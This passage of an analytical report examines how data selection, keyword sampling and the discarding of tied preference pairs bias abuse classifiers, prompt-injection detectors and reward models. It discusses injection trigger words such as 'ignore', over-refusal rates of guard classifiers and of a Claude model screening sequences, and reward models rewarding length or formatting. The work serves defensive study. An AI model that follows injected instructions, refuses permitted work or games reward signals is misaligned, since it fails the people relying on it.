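Wiegand and colleagues compared collection methods across datasets from different sources, so the sources might explain some of the differences. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) applied both methods to the same source. It used the Kaggle dataset of Wikipedia discussions and a larger set of 1.8 million posts from the Civil Comments platform.

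From each, they drew random samples and samples of posts containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They also sampled Civil Comments posts that mentioned Trump. Each sample had 20,000 posts. The F1 scores for detecting abusive posts, averaged over three samples, were:

| Source | Random sample | Broad topics | "Trump" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions | 65.59 | 51.95 | – |
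| Civil Comments | 33.70 | 28.85 | 38.93 |

These scores cover only the abusive class, so they aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. Switching the source changed F1 by 32 points for random samples and 23 for broad topics. Switching the sampling method within a source changed it by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. The narrow-topic sample scored higher than the random sample, perhaps because 13.6% of its posts were abusive, compared with 8.1% of the random sample.

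Razo and Kübler concluded that the data source often matters more than the sampling method. They also cast doubt on the word list that Wiegand and colleagues had used to separate open abuse from subtler abuse, because 77% of the non-abusive posts in a random sample of Wikipedia posts contained a word from it.

This is a good reason not to treat differences in F1 between datasets as a measure of sampling bias, but it is a weaker challenge to the football result. Razo and Kübler trained and tested on samples collected in the same way, so a classifier that had learned a false rule about a topic could still have scored well, as happened on the Waseem dataset. They left testing on samples with different biases from the training data to future work.

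### Separating collider bias from other faults

The football problem arose mainly because the classifier had almost no harmless examples about football. The Waseem dataset contains tweets that were found with search terms and labelled afterwards, so selection depended on the text alone. Ordinary football tweets contained none of the search terms, so they never entered the dataset. In the first example, by contrast, the keyword search for harmful transcripts caused collider bias.

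The concentration of authors is closer to confounding. A person's interests and opinions affect both the words they use and whether they write abuse, so words and abuse would be correlated in that person's tweets even if the dataset included all of them. But the dataset gave a few people far more weight than they have on Twitter, so classifiers treat those people's subjects and style as signs of abuse when others write in the same way.

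A training set can also have many harmless examples that cover too few topics. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) sorted a set of Wikipedia comments and a set of tweets with the same topic model. Topics specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and deleting articles, accounted for 58% of the harmless comments but only 21% of the harmless tweets. A classifier trained only on the Wikipedia-specific comments labeled many normal tweets toxic, apparently because they differed from its harmless examples.

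The researchers then removed the harmless comments on those subjects from the full training set. The classifier's accuracy rose from 35% to 40% on tweets labelled racist and from 96% to 97% on normal tweets, while its F1 on Wikipedia stayed the same. Changing only the ratio of toxic to harmless comments had raised one kind of accuracy but lowered the other, so the topics seem to have mattered. This is direct evidence that the choice of harmless examples affects a classifier's errors on other data, though the effect was small.

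Keyword searches also leave out harmful examples. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, avoided a fixed word list. They scored a large random sample of tweets with models trained on older datasets, then had people label a selection of the tweets that at least one model had scored highly. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known hate word, they found about 15 without one, which a dataset built only by searching for those words would miss.

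When Rahman and colleagues trained BERT on their own dataset, it caught 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets with a known hate word and 4 of the 15 without one. It wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless tweets with such a word and 4% of those without. But the words did predict hate in this test set, where 19% of the tweets containing them were hateful, compared with 5% of the rest. A classifier can therefore wrongly flag more tweets with these words because the words are useful evidence, so a higher false alarm rate does not prove that the training data exaggerated their connection to hate.

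### Choosing examples from live traffic

A developer with its own traffic can find rare harms without a word list by using active learning, in which a model helps choose which examples people label next. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version for OpenAI's moderation system. OpenAI took a large random sample of production traffic and scored it with its latest model. People then labelled a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores and texts the model was most uncertain about.

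About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of a purely random selection. Markov and colleagues tested the method by starting with 6,000 public examples and adding about 2,000 production examples in each of three rounds. Classifiers trained on the actively chosen examples improved more in every category than those trained on random ones when tested on the same production texts.

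Active learning changes the mix of texts, but it doesn't have to create collider bias, because selection can depend on the text alone. The random share also covers kinds of text that the model would not select. OpenAI's procedure adjusted the selection using metadata, which could cause the same problem as account history in the chemistry example.

The mistakes that Markov and colleagues describe seem to have come mostly from other data. The model sometimes classified the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. The training data had 21 examples with that phrase, all from a public test suite, and 17 of them were undesired. The model also gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, which the researchers thought was probably because many of their hateful examples came from academic datasets of short tweets.

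If the developers added hateful tweets without adding harmless ones at a similar rate, this would be collider bias, because being a tweet would make a text more likely to be selected only if it was hateful. Markov and colleagues don't report enough about the harmless examples to show whether this happened. They also describe both causes as possible or likely, but don't test either by removing the examples and retraining.

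They did test a broader remedy, adding 69,000 synthetic examples to a training set of about 90,000 public ones. Many of the synthetic examples were built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The subject could be a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. The model's score for finding hateful content, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The added examples helped, but the test doesn't isolate their effect on phrases like "all immigrants".

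### Training data for language-model safeguards

Recent safety classifiers often learn from several public collections at once. In a typical mixture, *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) used about 128,000 examples from four collections, with 68% from one called WildGuard. If the collections contain different proportions of harmful text, anything that identifies a collection, such as its formatting, can help predict the label. The classifier may therefore have learned to rely on such features, but the mixture alone doesn't show that it did.

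Other developers generate much of their data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's method, in which a language model writes training examples guided by written rules about what content is permitted and forbidden. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found it could reduce false alarms by finding harmless subjects that an earlier classifier had blocked too often, adding examples of them, and retraining. One would expect this result if a lack of such examples had caused some of the false alarms, though the paper gives no figures for this experiment.

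Synthetic data can have collection problems too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

This is close to a pure case of collider bias, because both language and harm determined which texts entered the data. A Chinese text could enter only if it was harmful. The developers then translated harmful and harmless examples in pairs. Their explanation is very plausible given how they built the original data, but the report gives no error rates for the two designs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

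HaloGuard applies the same idea to vocabulary. For each kind of harmful request, its training data includes a generated harmless request on the same topic, with similar words but a legitimate purpose. The data also includes ordinary harmless prompts, because a classifier that can tell malware research from malware development may still block everyday requests. The smaller version of HaloGuard had an average false-positive rate of 4.3% across seven benchmarks.

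### False alarms on harmless text

Several benchmarks test whether classifiers flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. XSTest, for example, includes questions such as how to kill a computer process. On its harmless prompts, the classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) had a false-positive rate of 4.8%, and the one in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) had 4.0%.

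Another benchmark, NotInject, tests classifiers that detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built it from 339 harmless prompts, each containing one to three words common in attacks, such as "ignore". At the time, the classifiers PromptGuard and ProtectAIv2 wrongly flagged 99% and 43% of the prompts, respectively.

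Newer classifiers do much better. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Classifiers can therefore avoid severe overreaction to these words, but some current ones still overreact mildly.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, removed the trigger words from the 113 NotInject prompts that had three of them. The false-alarm rate fell from 54% to 24% for the classifier ProtectAIv2 and from 11.5% to 1.7% for PromptGuard2. Deepset's rate barely changed, from 88% to 87%, so most of its false alarms had some other cause.

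The experiment shows that the words cause false alarms in some classifiers, but not why the classifiers learned to react to them, because Li and colleagues changed the prompts and not the training data. The words could be more common in the collected attacks than in real ones, or equally common in both.

Results also depend heavily on the test. StruQ is a defence that trains the language model itself to resist injected instructions. Li and colleagues found that models with StruQ refused 12% to 15% of the prompts with three trigger words. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports a rate of about 70% on a different set of 61 harmless samples, which included software documentation about how to "ignore whitespace differences". The paper attributes the errors to a learned association between trigger words and attacks. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the error rates alone don't establish where the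 association came from.

The figures conflict even for LakeraGuard, a commercial product. Li and Liu's results imply about 42 false alarms on all 339 NotInject prompts, while Li and colleagues' results imply 66 on just 113 of them. The product may have changed between the tests, or the two teams may have used it differently.

Many false alarms are not triggered by particular words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that about half of the harmless comments GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive terms. Some apparent false alarms may be correct. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that flagged harmless figurative uses of phrases like "burn it down", but it also reports that many of the classifier's supposed errors were prompts about topics such as covert poisoning or planned theft, which the benchmark had arguably mislabelled as safe.

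Selection can also affect measured false alarm rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Dropping the refusals removes most of the toxins from the sample, and refused harmless sequences no longer count as false alarms. Counting refusals as warnings instead changed the measured share of toxins detected by about a factor of ten.

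### Changing the training data

Li and Liu provide some of the strongest evidence that the choice of training examples can cause false alarms, because they changed the examples and retrained the classifier. They started with attacks and harmless text from 20 public datasets, then added 435 generated attacks in formats that were rare in those datasets, such as emails and spreadsheets.

They then fed every token in the classifier's vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) into it separately. No single token is an attack, so any that the classifier flagged revealed a false association. Li and Liu had a language model write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens, added them to the data and trained from scratch. The results were:

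| Training data | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original datasets | 25% | 70% |
| With 435 more attacks | 36% | 76% |
| With 1,000 more harmless prompts | 11% | 72% |
| With both | 13% | 77% |

A few hundred extra attacks in a dataset of about 77,000 examples made the classifier flag harmless prompts more often. The extra harmless prompts more than reversed this without reducing the share of attacks it caught. But the false associations were hard to remove once learned. When Li and Liu trained the existing classifier further instead of training a new one, its false-alarm rate fell only from 36% to 32%.

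The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated, because the same language model wrote both the 1,000 training prompts and the NotInject test, using the same basic instructions. The classifier could have learned to recognise that model's style as harmless. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since accuracy on harmless prompts from two other benchmarks also rose, from 81% to 86%, when Li and Liu added the 1,000 prompts to the data with the extra attacks.

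The experiment is strong evidence that the classifier had too few harmless examples containing the suspect tokens. It is less clear whether collider bias contributed. The attacks and the harmless texts came largely from different datasets, so those tokens may have predicted attacks more strongly in the collected data than in real traffic. To find out, Li and Liu would have needed to know how often the tokens occur in real attacks and in real harmless prompts.

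## What discarding ties and split votes does to preference data

When developers drop preference pairs that annotators call close or disagree about, the effect on the reward model depends on why the annotators disagreed. If they apply the same standard with some noise, dropping close pairs makes quality and style correlated but does not change how the reward model weighs them. If they apply different standards, the dropped pairs may be the only ones that show which standard matters more.

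### Which pairs developers drop

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to look harder for differences instead of staying neutral.

For each pair, they kept the three votes closest to each other, then dropped the 10% of pairs in which those votes spanned more than two points. They averaged the three votes for each remaining pair, rounded to a whole number, and dropped the 22% of these pairs that rounded to zero. In total, they dropped about 30% of the original pairs.

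Together, these rules keep only pairs with three votes for the same winner, although up to two other annotators may have disagreed. The scale jumps from −1 to 1, so votes for different winners are at least two points apart. If the three votes are split, the pair passes the first rule only when every vote is −1 or 1. The average is then 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to zero, so the second rule removes the pair.

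Many of the dropped pairs were probably real ties. The annotators had also rated each response's helpfulness separately, and in about two thirds of the pairs that averaged zero, the two responses had equal ratings. In the other third, one response was rated at least a point more helpful, which Wang and colleagues attribute to disagreement among annotators.

Filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.878 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing disagreements always raises kappa, so the increase is little evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate.

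In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same rules to a larger collection. They published the pairs that averaged zero but did not train reward models on them. In training, they weighted "much better" pairs three times as heavily as "slightly better" ones, which discounts close pairs without discarding them. They also instructed annotators who considered two responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one, so a true tie could enter the training data as a unanimous win for the shorter response.

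Nvidia's later models build on this work. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3, votes from the public website Arena, and synthetic safety examples. Its six-point ranking scale has no option for a tie, although Arena lets users declare one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the HelpSteer3 and Arena data, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds newly collected preferences.

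Other developers use similar filters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which three annotators judge each pair and the developer discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two votes out of three is 67%, so this rule also keeps only unanimous pairs. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), researchers had several language models vote on which of two stories was better and kept only the pairs with high agreement, even though taste in stories presumably varies a lot.

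Some filters compare the recorded label with a model's prediction. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the automatic stage, they accepted a pair if their current reward model scored the recorded winner higher, and otherwise sent it to language-model judges. They also trained a separate reward model on human-verified labels and used its agreement as a further test. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare 13 cleaning methods, some of which rely on votes by several reward models.

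Test sets for reward models also exclude contested pairs. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its benchmark samples because annotators could not agree on a winner. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports and discussed their disagreements, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. Such a test would not penalize a reward model for handling contested pairs badly.

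Some developers keep these pairs instead of dropping them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) counts a tie as zero and trains its reward model to predict the average of the annotators' votes, so a split vote becomes a target near zero.

### If annotators share one scale

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B. Let q be A's lead in quality and z its lead in style, with negative values when B is ahead. The margin by which annotators prefer A is:

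M = q + bz + noise

A wins if M is positive. Let q and z be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let b = 0.5, so that style counts half as much as quality, and let the noise be normal with variance 0.75. The variance of M, written V, is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2. The developer drops the half of the pairs with the smallest |M|, those with margins between −0.95 and 0.95.

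Let k be the average of M² among the kept pairs, divided by V. For a normal distribution with the middle half removed, k is 1.857. The filter affects q and z only through M, so among the kept pairs:

covariance of q and z = b(k − 1)/V = 0.214

variance of q = 1 + (k − 1)/V = 1.429

variance of z = 1 + b²(k − 1)/V = 1.107

correlation = 0.214 / √(1.429 × 1.107) ≈ 0.17

The filter has created a correlation between quality and style, two independent features, because the developer selected on the margin M, which is a collider (quality → M ← style).

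The correlation in Berkson's hospital was negative because either disease was enough for admission. Here the differences in quality and style can cancel out. If A leads by one point on both features, the developer keeps the pair 74% of the time. If A leads by one point on quality and trails by one on style, the margin tends to be small, and the developer keeps the pair only 35% of the time. The same percentages apply with A and B swapped, so this is the "both or neither" pattern from earlier, which produces a positive correlation.

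The sign of the correlation between quality and style also depends on how a researcher records the pairs. If the researcher subtracts the loser's features from the winner's, instead of B's from A's, the correlation is −0.20 before the developer drops any pairs and −0.25 in the kept data. It is negative because a winner that was no better in quality probably won on style, which is Berkson's "explaining away" again. A correlation between quality and style in a preference dataset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher calculated it.

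### Why the reward direction stays the same

The reward model has to learn how the chance that A wins depends on q and z. Write u for the part of the margin that comes from the features, q + bz. Among kept pairs:

P(A wins | q, z, kept) = P(M > 0.95 | u) / [P(M > 0.95 | u) + P(M < −0.95 | u)]

The right-hand side depends on q and z only through u. A one-point lead in quality with no difference in style gives the same u as a two-point lead in style with no difference in quality. A is as likely to win in one case as in the other, with or without the filter, so a point of style is still worth half a point of quality.

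The developer keeps wins for A about six times as often as wins for B when u is 1, and equally often when u is 0. An uneven selection ratio can distort the weights, as with the chemistry questions, but here the ratio varies only with u, so it stretches the reward scale without changing the relative weights. With enough data, even an ordinary logistic regression on q and z would give the same ratio of weights, because the filter does not depend on how u divides into quality and style.

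| | All pairs | Kept half | Dropped half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between q and z | 0 | 0.17 | −0.30 |
| Higher-quality response wins | 75.0% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Better-styled response wins | 61.5% | 68.1% | 54.9% |
| A wins when u = 1 | 88% | 98% | 76% |
| Weight on style divided by weight on quality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The better-styled response wins 68% of kept pairs, compared with 61.5% of all pairs. This increase doesn't by itself show that filtering made the reward model put more weight on style, because the same filter also made quality a better predictor of which response wins. Comparing how often longer or better-formatted responses win before and after filtering is therefore a poor test. A better test is to compare the effect of length or formatting at equal quality with the effect of quality itself.

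The steeper scale can still affect later training. At u = 1, the Bradley-Terry lead that matches A's chance of winning rises from about 2.0 to 3.8 points. If the developer keeps the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, larger rewards will push the language model further from it. Raising the penalty would largely undo this.

The result doesn't require the reward model to measure quality perfectly. Suppose its only measure of quality is q plus a normal error with variance 1. It would then give style as much weight as that noisy measure, so the ratio would be 1 instead of 0.5. That is a fault, but the filter doesn't cause it, since the ratio would be 1 whether or not close pairs were dropped.

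Some developers keep only close pairs instead. *DeepResearch RewardBench* excludes pairs whose scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100, to make the test difficult. In the model above, keeping only close pairs would make quality and style negatively correlated, as in the dropped half, but would again leave the relative weights unchanged.

A filter can also select pairs without using the annotators' judgments. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) describes keeping a pair only if a reference language model gives its two responses sufficiently different probabilities per token. The rule uses the size of the difference and not which response won, so the selection ratio is 1 for every pair of texts. The filter may still change which kinds of pairs are most common in the reward model's training data.

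### If annotators judge different things

Now suppose two annotators compare each pair. One always picks the more accurate response, and the other always picks the better-styled one. Accuracy and style are independent, and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs:

| | Share of all pairs | Accuracy annotator | Style annotator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better on both | 25% | A | A | Kept, A wins |
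| B is better on both | 25% | B | B | Kept, B wins |
| A is more accurate, B has better style | 25% | A | B | Dropped |
| B is more accurate, A has better style | 25% | B | A | Dropped |

The winner is better on both accuracy and style in every kept pair. A reward model therefore gets all of these pairs right whether it scores only accuracy, only style, or any positive mixture of the two. Collecting more pairs in the same way would not distinguish these models. Kappa would be 1 in the kept half, even though the two annotators agree no more often than chance across all pairs.

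The dropped half of the pairs contained the missing information. If the developer added a second annotator who judged accuracy, the more accurate response would get two of the three votes in every dropped pair. Training on majority votes for all pairs, but not on unanimous pairs alone, would therefore reveal that accuracy decides the majority.

Agreement is a collider here too, because accuracy and style both affect whether a comparison is kept. The harm comes from the comparisons missing from the data, as it did with the restaurant reviews, since the filter doesn't make any label wrong.

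### Why the easier feature may win

If several rules fit the data equally well, the way a model learns determines which one it ends up with. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the push that a pair gives during training is proportional to how far the model's probability for the recorded winner falls short of 100%. That probability starts at 50%. Length and formatting are easy to detect, while judging accuracy may require knowledge of the subject. If the model soon scores the winner four points higher on style alone, the probability reaches 98%, and the pair then provides little pressure to learn about accuracy.

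Reward models do rely on such features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges, which preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. One of its remedies is to add pairs in which the response with the suspect feature loses, which are the kind of pairs that the unanimity rule removes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models often rely on several such features at once, so removing one may not be enough.

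Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, study data with a similar weakness. Some developers skip annotation by generating two responses with a large and a small language model, then recording the large model's response as the winner. If a stylistic feature appears in a share p₁ of the large model's responses and p₂ of the small model's, that feature alone can identify the winner with an accuracy of:

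1/2 + |p₁ − p₂|/2

For example, if the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the winner 75% of the time. The overall figure can also understate how well a feature predicts the winner within a subject. If the large model used headings 40 percentage points more often in maths and 40 points less often in coding, headings would predict the winner no better than chance across an equal mix of the two, but would still identify it 70% of the time within each subject.

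Curci and colleagues trained a small language model by direct preference optimization. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 percentage points with the original data, which came from many models, but fell by 0.1 points on average with data from fixed pairs of models. They also found signs during training that the model was exploiting stylistic features. This supports the idea that a model may rely on style, the easier signal to learn, when style and quality are correlated. But the correlation here comes from confounding, because the model that writes a response affects both its quality and its style.

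This doesn't always happen. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using the same approach with winners from a 32-billion-parameter model and losers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The average benchmark score of the developers' own model rose from 70.3 to 72.9. A model can evidently learn something useful from a clear gap between winner and loser, even when style could also explain the label.

### Inconsistent annotators and filters that use models

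The example of accuracy and style annotators is extreme because each applies a single criterion without error. Suppose instead that three annotators vote independently, two judging accuracy and one judging style, and each picks the better response on their own criterion 90% of the time. When the criteria conflict, all three sometimes agree because at least one of them makes an error. These agreements favour the more accurate response 90% of the time, so discarding split votes doesn't entirely remove the information about which criterion matters more.

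Keeping only unanimous pairs reduces the share of conflicting pairs from half to 11%. If each annotator were right 99% of the time, the share would fall to 1%. Careful annotators with different standards therefore leave the reward model less evidence about how to weigh those standards than careless ones do.

Filtering with an existing reward model can create the same problem. If that model gives long responses higher scores, requiring its agreement removes pairs in which a short response won. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by also using human-verified labels and language-model judges. In the hard cases of the benchmark RM-Bench, the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model got 86.5% of these cases right, compared with 62.8% for the best earlier model they list, so extensive filtering evidently does not have to produce a reward model that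 scores responses by their style.

### Noise, different criteria or easy agreement

Developers describe disagreement in both ways. Wang and colleagues dropped HelpSteer2 pairs that averaged zero because low-confidence preferences might add noise, which fits a shared scale. *DeepResearch RewardBench* says of its unresolved cases that the responses "might each possess unique advantages", which fits different criteria. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues allow for both, suggesting that a large spread means either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important.

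Individual votes on the dropped pairs could help distinguish the two explanations. If annotators share a scale, those votes should depend on the same features as the votes on other pairs, but less strongly. If they have different criteria, the same people should repeatedly take the same side when accuracy and style conflict. A developer who stores only the final label cannot check this. Both explanations probably apply to real annotators, and studies of annotators' reasons can help estimate how much of the disagreement each accounts for.

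Annotators may also share all their criteria but find style easier to judge than accuracy. Suppose half of the pairs differ only in accuracy and the other half only in formatting. Three annotators vote independently, and each identifies the more accurate response 70% of the time and the better-formatted one 90% of the time. All three agree on 37% of the accuracy pairs and 73% of the formatting pairs. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, formatting pairs rise from half of the data to two thirds.

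Discarding split votes changes the mix of features the data cover, but not necessarily the reward direction. If independent annotators have the same chance of choosing A, requiring three of them to agree triples the log-odds of A winning among the pairs that remain. This applies to both accuracy and formatting, so a model that learned both rates exactly would weigh the two features in the same ratio as before. The labels on accuracy pairs also become more reliable, because 93% of unanimous verdicts are correct, compared with 78% of majority verdicts. A model trained only briefly might still learn more about formatting, because it would train on twice as many examples of it. Brief training is common, since reward models of this kind tend to overfit after one pass through the data.

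HelpSteer3 shows that reward models can differ in how much they rely on style even when their training data was filtered by the same rule. Preferred responses were 9% to 19% longer than the others in its three mostly English subsets, but only 4% longer in its multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English subsets and another on the multilingual one. Both chose the better of two concise responses about 85% of the time. When the worse response was replaced with a verbose version, the English model's success rate fell to 60% and the multilingual model's to 78%.

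The difference grew when they used the reward models to train a language model. Training with the English reward model increased the language model's average response length on one benchmark from about 1,800 characters to 6,900, while training with the multilingual one barely changed it.

Dropping close pairs does not explain this difference well. The multilingual ratings clustered near zero, so the rule probably removed a larger share of them, yet the reward model trained on the remaining pairs relied less on length. The two groups of annotators also worked for different vendors and judged different prompts, and either could explain the difference. A test of the rule's effect would need to compare reward models trained on the same collection with and without the dropped pairs.

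## Reward-model experiments with ties and filtered pairs

Some experiments suggest that reward models learn more from clear preference pairs than from close ones, which supports filtering out close pairs. Others show that adding ties makes a model rely less on features such as length, which seems to support keeping ties. But the added ties were artificial, and none of these experiments compared training on the same pool of pairs with and without its natural ties.

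The choice of test data can also hide harm. In the earlier example of unanimous pairs, a researcher who filtered the test pairs the same way as the training pairs could not distinguish a reward model that scored only style from one that scored only accuracy.

### Keeping the pairs with large score gaps

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model on all their pairs, which came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 pairs. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two responses in each pair, kept the pairs with the largest gaps, and trained new reward models on those. With GPT-4 as the judge, language models trained using the filtered data gave better responses. Filtering also helped direct preference optimization.

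Lin and colleagues drew 1,000 test pairs at random and don't describe filtering them, so an easy test set probably doesn't explain the result. The higher "calibrated accuracy" they report is misleading, though, because they compute it from the reward model's own score gaps. Dropping close pairs can stretch those gaps, as in the earlier shared-scale example, so calibrated accuracy can rise without the reward model getting better at choosing.

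Close pairs seemed to have less reliable labels. GPT-4 compared the responses in each of 512 training pairs 12 times. Its choice matched the recorded label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. Some of these matches may reflect preferences that GPT-4 shares with the reward model.

The theoretical argument for the filter is weaker. Let p be the chance that an annotator would choose the recorded winner. Lin and colleagues estimate the error from using a single label as:

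average of (1 − p)² × average of (score gap)²

They conclude that pairs with high p are best. But multiplying the two averages is exact only if p and the gap are unrelated, and in their model the gap determines p. For a single pair, the error is ((1 − p) × gap)². This is 0 when the scores are equal, so by this measure the closest pairs do no harm. The error peaks at about 0.08 when the gap is 1.3 and falls to 0.02 when the gap is 3.

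Like the reference-model filter described earlier, this one ignores which response won. It therefore shouldn't create collider bias, except through any influence that a pair's own label had on the first reward model. But it can still drop important pairs, such as a long, poor response and a short, good one that get similar scores because the first model overvalues length.

### Why studies of easy and hard pairs disagree

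Other researchers have found that hard pairs, with small score gaps, make better training data. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate the effect of difficulty from other differences between the studies. They assumed an oracle reward model, whose scores are correct by definition, and sorted pairs by its score gaps. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially for smaller models. Training on only the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on all the data, and easy pairs still did better when the researchers added noise to the scores.

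An oracle removes an ambiguity that could explain some of the conflicting results. When an ordinary reward model gives two responses similar scores, they may be equally good, or the model may have failed to detect a difference in quality. Depending on which reward model sorted the pairs, a study that trains on the hardest ones could therefore be using uninformative pairs or pairs the model still has to learn from.

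But using an oracle also means treating a single scale as correct, so the experiment can't show what happens when annotators apply different standards. The published summary doesn't specify whether the test pairs were filtered. If they were, the advantage of easy training pairs could partly reflect their similarity to the test pairs.

Even on a single scale, not all close pairs are alike. Suppose a point of quality is worth one point of reward and a point of style is worth half a point. In a logistic regression, the information that a pair gives about the weight on style is p(1 − p)z², where p is now the chance that response A wins and z is the difference in style:

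| A's lead in quality | A's lead in style | Chance that A wins | Information about style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 1 | −2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 50% | 0.01 |

The last two pairs are equally close, so a filter based on score gaps would drop both. One is almost useless because its responses barely differ, but the other is the most informative of the three because its responses differ greatly in ways that cancel out. If most close pairs have responses that barely differ, filtering could improve average results and still make it harder to learn how much style matters.

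*Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li's benchmark of data-cleaning methods, is the broadest comparison of filters. It compares how well language models perform after training on the cleaned data, across several datasets, models and training algorithms. This kind of test can use new responses instead of held-out preference pairs, which avoids the problem of a filtered test set. The results still depend on who scores the responses. If a judge favored long answers, a filter that made the language model wordier would score better.

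### How training gives weight to a spurious feature

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical claim about ties. The paper analyses direct preference optimization for a model that scores responses with a weighted sum of features. Training is then a logistic regression on feature differences, and ordinary reward-model training is a special case.

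Let μ be the average of the winner's features minus the loser's, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of these differences. If score differences stay small, training settles on the weights w that satisfy:

Σw = (2/β)μ

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and w is the change from that model's weights. Suppose there is one feature that measures quality and one spurious feature, such as length, each scaled so that its average squared difference is 1. The equation then gives:

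spurious weight = (2/β) × [μ_s/(1 − ρ²) − ρμ_q/(1 − ρ²)]

μ_q and μ_s are the winners' average leads in quality and length, and ρ is the average product of the two differences. Moya and colleagues call the part with μ_s "mean spurious bias": if winners tend to be longer, training rewards length. They call the part with ρμ_q "correlation leakage", because the correlation lets the signal about quality affect the weight on length.

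Moya and colleagues prove that if μ_s or ρ is nonzero, the spurious weight is generally nonzero too, even with unlimited data. The exception is when the two parts cancel exactly. They set this case aside because the values of μ and Σ that produce it form a set of measure zero.

### When the two parts cancel

However, annotators don't produce arbitrary values of μ and Σ. If they choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and care only about quality, we should expect exact cancellation.

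To see why, let d be the features of response A minus those of response B, and let w* be the annotators' true weights. When score differences are small, the chance that A wins is approximately 1/2 + βw*·d/4. The difference between the winner's and loser's features is d when A wins and −d when B wins, so its average is:

μ = (β/2)Σw*

Substituting this into the equation for the learned weights gives w = w*, so if the annotators give length no weight, the trained model doesn't either.

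For example, let ρ = 0.5 and μ_q = 0.1. Winners are then longer by 0.05 on average, only because better responses tend to be longer. The mean-bias part is 0.05/0.75 = 0.067 and the leakage part is 0.5 × 0.1/0.75 = 0.067, so they cancel and the spurious weight is zero. The weight is positive only if winners are longer than their higher quality would predict. If they were longer by 0.08 on average, the bracket would equal 0.04.

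The result holds for score differences of any size, because a logistic regression that includes the right features recovers the true weights when it has enough varied data. The theorem is therefore correct for arbitrary averages, but it does not show that a correlation between quality and length is enough to make a model reward length without something else preventing the cancellation.

### What prevents it in the experiments

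The experiments by Moya and colleagues include several things that do:

| Experiment | Why the spurious features receive weight |
|---|---|
| Linear model, no annotators | The researchers set the average differences directly, without a labelling rule |
| Linear model, annotators who weigh every feature | The annotators really do care about the spurious features |
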